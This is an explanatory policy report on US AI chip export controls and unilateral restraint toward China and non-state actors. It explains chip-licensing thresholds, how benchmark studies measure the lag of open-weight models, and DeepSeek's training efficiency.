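# Can export controls or one country's restraint limit the AI models of authoritarian states and non-state actors?

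## The question, the terms and what would count as an answer

Export controls on artificial intelligence (AI) require a government licence before certain chips, software or models go to certain foreign buyers. The United States has applied them to advanced AI chips since October 2022, chiefly to hold back China. People sometimes defend unilateral restraint on the same grounds. Under this policy, one government or developer stops or delays building or releasing a model, without a matching commitment from anyone else, to keep a dangerous ability from appearing or spreading. Both policies depend on what others do, because a chip control achieves little if the buyer finds the same computing power elsewhere, and one company's restraint keeps a model out of reach only until another company builds it.

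The American AI industry is split over the chip controls. In December 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told members of Congress that a ban on all chip sales to China would push the country to build up its own industry. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, had argued in January, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), that China will develop its own chips in any case, that this will take many years, and that American sales in the meantime only help it along. Both men have a commercial interest in the policy, since Nvidia wants a market that Huang has put at $50 billion and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

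Amodei and Huang disagree about whether selling American chips to China would weaken its drive to make its own. Amodei assumes it would not, so sales would only make China stronger. Huang thinks a steady supply would. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, sides with Amodei because Beijing sought self-sufficiency before the American controls took shape after 2019 (FDD, 2025). Beijing's restrictions in 2026 on buying the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip that Washington had already licensed, also fit his view. But China had been under controls for years by then, and its caution may be partly a result of them. Kumar (2025), in *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war*, goes further than Huang and argues that China can succeed in AI without the chips. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* disagrees with both. It says claims that the controls are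 backfiring overstate how fast and how well Chinese firms have replaced American technology.

Some developers expect AI systems to take over much of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and some of them want speed limits on development before that happens. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, written by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds and published in December 2026, links this call for restraint to the chip controls. Those who want limits argue that the United States can safely slow down only if China does too, and that tight controls are the way to slow China. Anyone who doubts that the controls work therefore has a reason to doubt that the United States can safely pause.

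### How developers make a model and how users reach it

A large AI model is a program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on a user's input and returns text, code or images. Its developers first design the architecture, which is the arrangement of those operations, but the model is not useful until it is trained. In pretraining, they feed it enormous quantities of text and other data while an algorithm checks its outputs and adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, so that its predictions gradually improve. A model often has many billions of weights. In post-training, developers adjust the weights again using selected examples and graded answers until the model follows instructions and can work through multi-step problems.

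The weights are the part of an AI model worth guarding. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, explained why in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule the Trump administration later rescinded. It said that architectures and supporting code are often public or can be reverse engineered, while new weights require another round of training. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it.

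Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models, and it depends on the number and quality of the chips and on how long they run. Training a model takes an immense amount of simple arithmetic, which developers do on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that carry out many calculations at once. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, puts the number of GPUs behind GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 25,000. Running a finished model also takes chips, because every answer requires new calculations, and a service with more users needs more chips. The demand for compute to run models has grown. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before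 they answer. A country short of compute may fail to train a leading model, or it may train one but be unable to serve it to many people.

Users get access to a model in one of two ways. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights and users send requests over the internet, so the developer can watch for misuse, refuse a customer or switch the service off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall them afterwards, users can remove the safeguards, and no developer can see the misuse. Users still need hardware to run the model they download. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in October 2026, has around three trillion parameters, and according to news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, running a model of that size takes very powerful machines. A small group might be able to rent such machines.

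In mid-2026 the leading American models were hosted and the leading Chinese ones were open-weight. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* treats this difference as more certain than any ranking of the models' quality. Rivals can still acquire some of a hosted model's abilities without having its weights, by collecting its answers and training their own model on them, a method called distillation.

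### Where a state can act

A government that wants to keep such models from someone can restrict chips, restrict the finished models, or hold back development and release in its own country.

Chips have the advantage of being physical objects, and a developer at the frontier (the highest general capability reached anywhere at a given date) needs thousands of them. The US chip controls cover the equipment for making advanced AI chips and the chips themselves, which the rules define largely by total processing performance, a measure of arithmetic power. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), these licence rules depend on officials being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, detect shipments diverted through third countries, and stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent power or combining many weaker chips. The rules themselves do not provide any of these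 abilities. In practice, this left a large gap. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that remote access, the use of chips in another country's data centre over the internet, supplied two-fifths of China's AI compute before a new American rule restricted it in November 2026.

Controls on models came later. The January 2025 framework would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the Trump administration withdrew it before its main requirements took effect. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts how the same administration went further in one respect in June 2026, ordering Anthropic to obtain licences before any foreigner could use its two most advanced hosted models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut both down for everyone. Such an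 order works through the company that runs the model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of a model once its weights are published, so controls have to apply at some other point. *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (Thorbecke) describes a Chinese proposal for export controls on China's own models, which would affect every country that relies on them.

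A country can restrain its own AI development without customs enforcement or cooperation from buyers. Restraint can also reduce spillover, the progress that followers make thanks to the leader's publications, products, outputs or staff. Its weakness is that it is limited by the length of the lead, the time between the first model to reach a capability and another group's first model to reach it. For the follower, this interval is the lag. US government evaluators put the best Chinese models roughly six to eight months behind in mid-2026. A one-year American pause would outlast that lead if Chinese developers kept their pace, but they would slow down too if much of their pace comes from spillover. As *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues, a short lead also weakens the case for sacrificing safety rules to preserve it, because the advantage lasts only months.

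### Four meanings of "restrained"

People who disagree about whether controls work are often measuring different things. In the most demanding sense, a rival is "restrained" only if it never obtains a capability. The official aim of the October 2022 controls came close to this, since it was to prevent certain foreign military and intelligence services from gaining the ability to develop advanced AI on their own. No evidence can establish that a rival will never obtain a capability, because one it lacks today may arrive next year. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in July 2026 British and American government testers set Moonshot's Kimi K3 to attack 41 known flaws in a browser component. It did not achieve the most severe outcome, the ability to run arbitrary code, in any of these cases, while the best closed models did so in about twenty. That result describes the gap on one date, and finding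 out how long it lasted requires evidence from later models.

A rival may also obtain the capability later than it otherwise would. Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that the controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. A delay is worth very little if the time goes unused, but six months is worth a good deal if software companies use it to repair the flaws that a new model can find.

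The other two senses concern a rival that already has the capability. The rival may have too few chips to serve many users or run many copies at once, or it may pay more for the capability. According to FDD, Chinese firms using weaker domestic chips face higher costs because they need more chips, more electricity and larger data centres for the same performance.

Kimi K3 shows how chip controls can fail at one aim and succeed at another. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026, and it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on many tests. Within days the company stopped taking new subscribers, which one commentator in Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3* attributed to demand exceeding its GPU capacity. If the controls were meant to keep China from having a model of that quality, they failed, but the halt in subscriptions may be evidence that they limited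 how many people a Chinese company could serve.

The second reading needs some caution, because compute is scarce everywhere and a rush of customers can overwhelm any provider. Moonshot had also promised to publish the weights by 27 July, after which companies with more chips could offer the model themselves. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, had to limit access to its R1 model in 2025, and AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) attributes this to a probable lack of chips. It also cites press reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may be unused, often in badly run data centres. Some of the shortage may therefore come from poor management rather than American export controls.

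### Whose access is at stake

China matters most because it is the only authoritarian state with developers near the frontier. All four senses matter for a government of that size. Military planning, mass surveillance and economic growth all need a model that runs at scale. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) stresses that countries also compete to spread AI through their economies, where smaller models trained on less advanced chips can be valuable. Controls aimed at the largest models do little to limit these smaller models.

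Russia, Iran and North Korea are, like China, on the American list of countries under arms embargo, which the Bureau of Industry and Security used in 2025 to define "countries of concern". None of the three has a developer near the frontier. They depend on what they can download, rent or buy, so the release decisions of Chinese and American companies affect them more directly than the size of any training cluster. Other authoritarian governments, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, buy American chips under licence. The United States aims to supply these chips on conditions and prevent them from being passed on, but the Bureau warned that some risk of theft or diversion remains even with an approved buyer in an allied country.

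Criminal and terrorist groups cannot afford the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to develop a leading model, but they can use other people's. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, criminals already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, and the Department of Homeland Security has judged that AI may lower the barriers to weapons of mass destruction for both states and non-state groups. Scale and cost offer less protection against users who need only a few successes. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre calculated in March 2026 that one full attempt by an AI model to attack a simulated company network cost about £65, though no public model had yet completed the attack from start to finish. Keeping a model on its developer's servers does not reliably prevent misuse either. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it linked to the Chinese state, using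 Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations.

### The counterfactual problem

Every verdict on the controls compares what happened with a counterfactual, which is what would have happened if China had not faced them. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so much depends on how carefully the person judging has imagined it.

AI Frontiers considers what would have happened without export controls on chipmaking equipment. In 2019 the Dutch company ASML would have sold its most advanced chipmaking machine to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, if the United States had not pressed the Dutch government to block the sale. SMIC would probably have bought more machines, the Chinese state would have added money, and SMIC might by now rank second in the world in advanced AI chips. Compared with that outcome, the controls did great damage to Chinese chipmaking. The blocked purchase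 is well established, but each later step is conjecture, including the assumption that SMIC would have mastered the machines quickly. The article sees much less room for a large effect on the quality of AI models, because American and Chinese models scored close together on standard tests in mid-2025.

Chinese progress under controls does not show that the controls caused it. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* cautions against judging from anecdotes and compares AI with solar panels and electric cars, where Chinese firms rose to the top without comparable American controls. Their success makes it harder to credit controls with China's success in AI. The opposite mistake is to credit a new rule with a trend that was already under way. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, a December 2026 opinion column in the Hindustan Times, cites a Reuters report that the latest controls were slowing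 Chinese developers within weeks, but says the American lead had been widening before then.

Projections have the same problem. Goujon and Reynolds estimate the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese firms under two American policies. If the United States lets Chinese firms rent chips through large American cloud companies, the ratio peaks at 7 to 1 in 2027 and falls by 2030 to 5 to 1, or to 3 to 1 if China's own chip production goes well. Under strict enforcement, the ratio reaches 12 to 1 in 2027, then 17 to 1 by 2030 if Chinese production goes poorly or 5 to 1 if it goes well. Either policy could therefore lead to a ratio of 5 to 1 in 2030, so an observer would also need to know how Chinese production had gone to tell whether strict enforcement had made any difference.

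Judging whether a control or a developer's restraint worked requires naming the capability and the party that wanted it, then comparing what happened with evidence of what would have happened otherwise. That evidence can be the earlier trend, a similar product that no rule covered, or the buyers' behaviour. Companies that risk prosecution to smuggle chips evidently cannot get enough of them legally, which is good evidence that a control restricts them but poor evidence of how many months it delays them. Judging a developer's restraint requires comparisons to establish both whether a rival would have built the model anyway and whether it would have done so as soon without the leader's work to learn from.

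## How far behind the leading models others are

Researchers usually measure the lag with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that they give to many models and score in the same way. Published estimates of the lag in 2026 ranged from about two to ten months, mainly because researchers used different tests and dates. One of the widest differences is between estimates of two and eight months for the same model.

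### How to calculate a lag

A model's lag is the time between its release and the release of the first model in the leading group to score at least as high. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) writes this as gap = D − T, where D is the day the follower's model came out and T is the earliest day on which any closed (hosted) model had reached the same score.

Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) applied the method in December to the major open-weight releases since May 2024. He used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, because it puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. The first closed model to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, a lag of 64 days.

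Raschka also gives a figure of 93 days for the same model, because another 29 days had passed by 3 December without any open-weight model scoring higher. The 64 days are the lag in the strict sense and will not change. The 93 days are the age of the best capability that anyone could download on 3 December, which grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. Measuring between releases therefore gives a longer figure for the same models than measuring on the day of a release, when the figure is shortest.

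Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, scored 323 when Amazon published its weights on 1 December. Claude Fable 5 had reached that level 175 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was about three months further behind than the best Chinese one. For earlier releases, Raschka puts the lag at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. It is hard to see a steady trend in these figures.

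### What the main studies found

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI progress, averages the gap between models over time instead of measuring it one release at a time. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. In October 2025 it found that the leading open-weight models trailed the most capable models by three months on average, or about seven ECI points. In May 2026 it put the average since January at four months, or eight points.

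Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the same measure, higher than the models Alibaba and Z.ai released that spring. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so K2.6 was at least five months behind. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, points out that evaluations over the past year consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones, even as commentators kept saying China was about to catch up.

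The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs Chinese open-weight models on its own servers and gives them the same tasks as American models. In April 2026, it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier (CAISI, 2026).

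CAISI combined the results using an approach based on item response theory, which psychologists developed to score exams. Each model counts as a student with an ability θ, and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI fitted this formula to results from 35 models to give each a single ability score. On this scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The formula predicts that GPT-5.5 will succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time. It assumes that a stronger model has the same advantage on every kind of task. This assumption fits DeepSeek V4 Pro poorly, because the model came within a few points of GPT-5.5 in mathematics but solved fewer than half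 as many cybersecurity problems.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that model, released in June, to be similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months. CAISI's April chart had shown the American lead growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected that the gap was roughly constant on the Artificial Analysis index, and added that CAISI probably has a political agenda. The shorter lag in July also casts doubt on the claim that the lead is growing, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

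Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests cyber skills separately because they bear most directly on misuse. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, tested models on 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and breaking encryption, with five attempts at each. It also tested them on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

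GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks. On the simulated attack, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI concluded that the leading open-weight models trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has only a few of them and cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to keep following a long plan. The true lag may be slightly shorter, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models.

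Later cyber results fall at the upper end of AISI's range. Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) placed Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed models on Epoch's index of cyber skills.

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated in September 2026 that China's open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind the leading models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. It used data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy. However, Mozilla's estimate is close to Epoch's, which was based on a different measure.

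In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) forecast a possible lag of up to nine months if tighter limits on renting chips and on distillation slowed Chinese developers. The article does not explain the basis for the nine-month figure, so the estimate should carry much less weight than the measured ones.

### Why the figures disagree

Several groups tested GLM-5.2 within weeks of its release. Their results imply that it was between just over three months and nearly seven months behind the leading models.

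| Who measured | Test | American model at a similar level | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | Cyber benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 4 months |
| CAISI | All fields combined | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | about 6 months |
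| AISI | Simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |

The choice of test matters even more for Kimi K3. On its release in July 2026, the evaluator Arena ranked it above the best American models at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took this to mean that China had caught up. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of "The Last Ones", while the best American models completed 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven.

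Some tests have become too easy to distinguish between the leading models. GLM-5.2 solved 98.6% of the problems on one of CAISI's mathematics benchmarks, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 97.1%. When almost every recent model scores near the maximum, a follower appears to have caught up even if it would fail on harder problems. For this reason, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue against measuring every year's models with one set of benchmarks. They divide the history of language models into three eras and test each era's models on benchmarks from that era. The eras are early scaling, reasoning models, and agents that carry out tasks with tools. By their count, the time open models take to catch up with an era's first closed model has halved with each new era.

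Developers can also train for the test, deliberately or by accident, because the questions in a public benchmark are available to anyone and may end up in the training data. Håvard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, checked for this by comparing results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions the testers keep secret. According to the Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, he found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

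DeepSeek V4 Pro shows the same pattern. The model was level with American models about two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but it was eight months behind on CAISI's tests. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which the model did badly. They included PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The two models were only seven points apart on a well-known public test of software engineering.

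The private results are the better guide to how a model will handle work it has not seen before, which is what an intelligence service or a criminal group would want it to do. But outsiders cannot inspect the questions and have to trust the tester.

Most studies date a model from its public release, but its developer has it well before then. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. If American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, the true lag is longer than the published one.

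The right date to use for a follower's model depends on who wants it. Moonshot opened the hosted version of Kimi K3 eleven days before the date it had promised for the weights. A Russian agency that wanted to run K3 on its own machines had to wait for the weights. Moonshot itself, and any Chinese ministry it chose to work with, had the model before either date. Studies that count from the release of the weights therefore overstate how far behind Chinese developers are, though they use the right date for users who can only download the model.

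Chance also affects estimates of the lag. Epoch's range of plausible scores for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 in April 2026, three days after K2.6 came out. Taken literally, the range allows for a lag of anywhere from eight months to none. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because some errors in the index would raise or lower all the scores together. Even so, a difference of a month or two between studies is weak evidence that one of them is wrong.

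### Gaps in points and gaps in months

Headlines often switch between giving the gap in points and giving it in time, and converting one to the other is imprecise. Epoch has estimated that the best score on its index rises by about 14 points a year. At that rate, the eight-point gap it found in early 2026 equals about seven months (8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9). But Epoch put the average lag in the same period at four months.

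Both figures can be right, because the leading score rises in jumps. Suppose a closed model scores 150 points in January and remains the best until May, when another closed model scores 158. If an open-weight model also scores 150 in May, it is four months behind the first closed model and eight points behind the second.

The four-month lag is the time followers took to reach a level that the leaders had already passed. The eight-point gap is a better basis for estimating when they will reach today's best model. If the followers also gain 14 points a year, they will need about seven months. That forecast will be wrong if their pace changes. AISI warns against assuming that open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in cyber skill that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

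Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how far the two measures can diverge. It came out 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1. A month later the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the index Raschka used, 31 points more than K3.1 Pro. Tom's Hardware reported that Fable 5.2 had 65 points and K3.1 Pro 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a separate composite score. In September the best open-weight model had trailed by three points on that index. Artificial Analysis changed its tests in the meantime, so the increase from three points to eighteen comes partly from the new tests and partly from better American models.

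A point on the same index can mean different things in different years. In October 2025, Epoch AI compared a seven-point gap to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but in the scores it published in 2026, those two models are less than three points apart. Saying that the gap grew from seven points to eight between the two studies would therefore be close to meaningless. It is safer to compare the gap in months, which grew from three to four.

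### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

Other developers lag behind the leaders partly because the first developer to reach a capability pays the most for it. Costs then fall as better chips provide more computing power per dollar and better training methods get the same performance from less computing power. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, a 2023 paper by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, describes two results. More developers can afford a model of a given quality (the access effect), and each developer can make a better model for the same money (the performance effect). The performance effect helps the richest developers too, so they can stay ahead while the capabilities they reached earlier spread to others.

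Suppose training a model costs $800 million and efficiency doubles every year. After three years, a developer with $100 million can train an equally good model, while a developer that still spends $800 million can train one with eight times the effective computing power. Poorer developers now have the original capability, but the richer developer is still ahead of them.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of the lag a chip shortage should cause. If the follower has 1/R of the leader's training compute, and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the follower needs log R ÷ log g years to reach what the leader can do now. With a tenth of the compute and efficiency tripling every year, that is about two years. The lags in the 2026 studies are much shorter. Perhaps Chinese training runs are closer in size to American ones than the two countries' total chip stocks suggest. Efficiency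 may also improve faster for followers, who can copy methods that already work and learn from the leaders' outputs.

Epoch's estimates of training compute give a minimum for how fast efficiency has improved. OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, whose first version, from March 2023, scores 126 on the ECI. DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴, roughly a fifth as many, to train the May 2025 version of R1, which scores 142. So within 26 months the compute needed to train a model as good as GPT-4 fell by at least four-fifths, halving every eleven months or faster. The true rate was probably higher because R1 was much better than GPT-4. Part of the reduction may come from R1's use of training data produced by other models, because R1's total excludes the compute used to produce that data.

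The price of using a model of a given ability has also fallen. On cyber tasks that both models could solve reliably, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is five months newer and about as capable on these tasks, cost $0.28. These figures use advertised prices, which may not cover the developer's costs. CAISI found a much smaller price difference when it compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with a small, cheap American model of similar overall ability, GPT-5.4 mini, instead of an older flagship. Across seven benchmarks, the Chinese model ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

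People without access to a data centre must also wait until someone makes a small model with the same ability. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models that fit on a consumer graphics card can match a capability within a year of it first appearing at the frontier, according to *Open-weight models*, its list of studies on the subject.

The estimate deserves some caution because it depends on benchmarks, and small models may do better on familiar tests than on new work. Late in 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B, which many people can run at home, scored 20 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, which people can run by renting a few powerful servers, scored 47.

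Because costs are falling, export controls are unlikely to block any particular capability permanently unless they are also tightened each year. A delay still gives people who defend computer networks what AISI calls preparation time, but four to seven months is short for an organisation that replaces its software every few years.

### The cause of a lag

None of these studies can show whether American chip controls caused the Chinese lag. Amazon faces no export controls and has enormous data centres, yet its open-weight model, Ergo, came out 175 days behind the frontier, almost three times the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon may have spent less on Ergo than it could have, or it may be less good at training models. Chinese companies could also lag for reasons unrelated to export controls.

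Chinese developers have other disadvantages. Qian notes that at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic, and that leading Chinese developers pay roughly an eighth of the American level. The chip controls may have caused some of this, since she also reports that the shortage of compute makes Chinese companies less attractive to researchers who want to try new ideas.

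Distillation and other spillover from the leaders shorten the lag. A steady lag of four months might mean that chip controls have little effect, or equally that they have a large effect which spillover cancels out. The lag alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations, which lead to opposite policies.

Differences between a model's skills are only weak evidence of what caused them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 may have learned general skills from the outputs of Anthropic's models, whose filters block advanced hacking requests. That would explain why K3 did well at coding but much worse at cyberattacks. But the test scores would look much the same if Moonshot had given hacking little attention in training.

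The timing of controls can also make their effect hard to judge. According to Cloutier and colleagues, the gap widens whenever a leading developer finds a new approach and narrows as others work out how to copy it. If a government tightened its controls just as a developer found a new approach, the gap would widen whether or not the controls had any effect. A government that tightened them later, when others were learning to copy the approach, might see the gap close and wrongly conclude that the controls had failed.

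## The chip controls of 2022 to 2025 and DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. It had trained the model on the H800, a chip that Nvidia designed to stay just outside the first version of the American chip controls. R1 was the first Chinese model to upend stock markets around the world, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. Many commentators concluded that the controls had failed, but whether R1 is evidence against them depends on what the rules covered when DeepSeek bought its chips.

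### The October 2022 rule and the H800

The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), required a licence to export certain AI chips to China, with a presumption that officials would refuse most applications. The Bureau wanted to limit China's use of the chips in weapons design, military planning, intelligence and surveillance.

A chip needed a licence only if it met thresholds for both computing speed and communication speed. Its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation (the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip works on) had to be at least 4,800. It also had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips.

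The Bureau later named the first measure total processing performance (TPP) and defined it more exactly:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip could in theory perform each second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because manufacturers count each step as two operations. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800, more than three times the threshold. The H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

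The H100 can also exchange 900 gigabytes a second with other chips, so it met both conditions. Nvidia cut that rate to 400 gigabytes a second, kept the H100's TPP and sold the modified chip in China as the H800. The H800 needed no licence because it did not meet the communication condition.

Slower links are a handicap because a large model does not fit on one chip. DeepSeek-V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, has 671 billion weights. At one byte each, the weights alone fill more than eight H800s, and training needs several times that space. Developers therefore spread a model over many chips, which exchange partial results at every step. Chips lose time when they have to wait for data, and how much they lose depends on how well engineers can schedule other work during the delays.

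### How the 2023 rule closed the gap

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded that chips just outside the 2022 limits were nearly as good for training AI. A senior official told reporters that the update focused on closing loopholes, according to Export Compliance Daily. The new rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), dropped the condition on communication speed, as National Law Review notes. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence however slow its links were, so the rule covered the H800.

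The Bureau also expected buyers to get round a limit on single chips by combining many smaller ones. To prevent this, it added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 needs a licence if its density is at least 5.92. If Nvidia cut an H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 4,000, below the main threshold, but would still need a licence because its density would be about 19.

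The Bureau set a middle tier below these limits for data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Sellers could ship these to China if they notified the Bureau first and it raised no objection within 25 days.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which falls just below the middle tier. It performs 148 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, for a TPP of 2,368, and its density is about 2.9. Nvidia could sell it without a licence or a notice until Washington added a separate requirement in April 2025.

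| Chip | TPP | Exchange rate with other chips (GB per second) | Performance density | Licence for China under the 2022 rule | Licence for China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 5,000 | 600 | about 6 | yes | yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | about 19 | yes | yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | about 19 | no | yes |
| H20 | about 2,400 | 900 | about 2.9 | no | no |

The H20 has less than a sixth of the H800's computing speed, but its links are as fast as the H100's and it has more memory. Neither rule limited memory. A chip running a model for users spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory, so the H20 is far better at running models than at training them.

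The 2023 rule took effect in the autumn, when the H800 had been on sale for at least seven months, so Chinese buyers had time to stockpile AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security had described a similar risk in reply to companies that wanted more notice of new rules, saying that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers acquire chipmaking machines and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

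### What DeepSeek did with its chips

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU hours, or a little under two months on that many chips. Training the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 hours and post-training took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, this comes to $5.576 million, the figure that made headlines.

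The total is small partly because V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token (a word or part of a word). Its mixture-of-experts design divides much of the model into sections called experts. For each token, a component called a router picks 8 of 256 experts, and a shared expert works on every token. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pretraining took roughly 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

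Mixture of experts reduces arithmetic but increases traffic between chips, because the experts for a given token may sit on different servers. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers. It also wrote a schedule called DualPipe that lets chips process one batch of data while they send and receive another. If one expert receives too many tokens, the other chips must wait for the chips that hold it, so during training DeepSeek kept making overloaded experts slightly less likely to be picked and underused ones slightly more likely.

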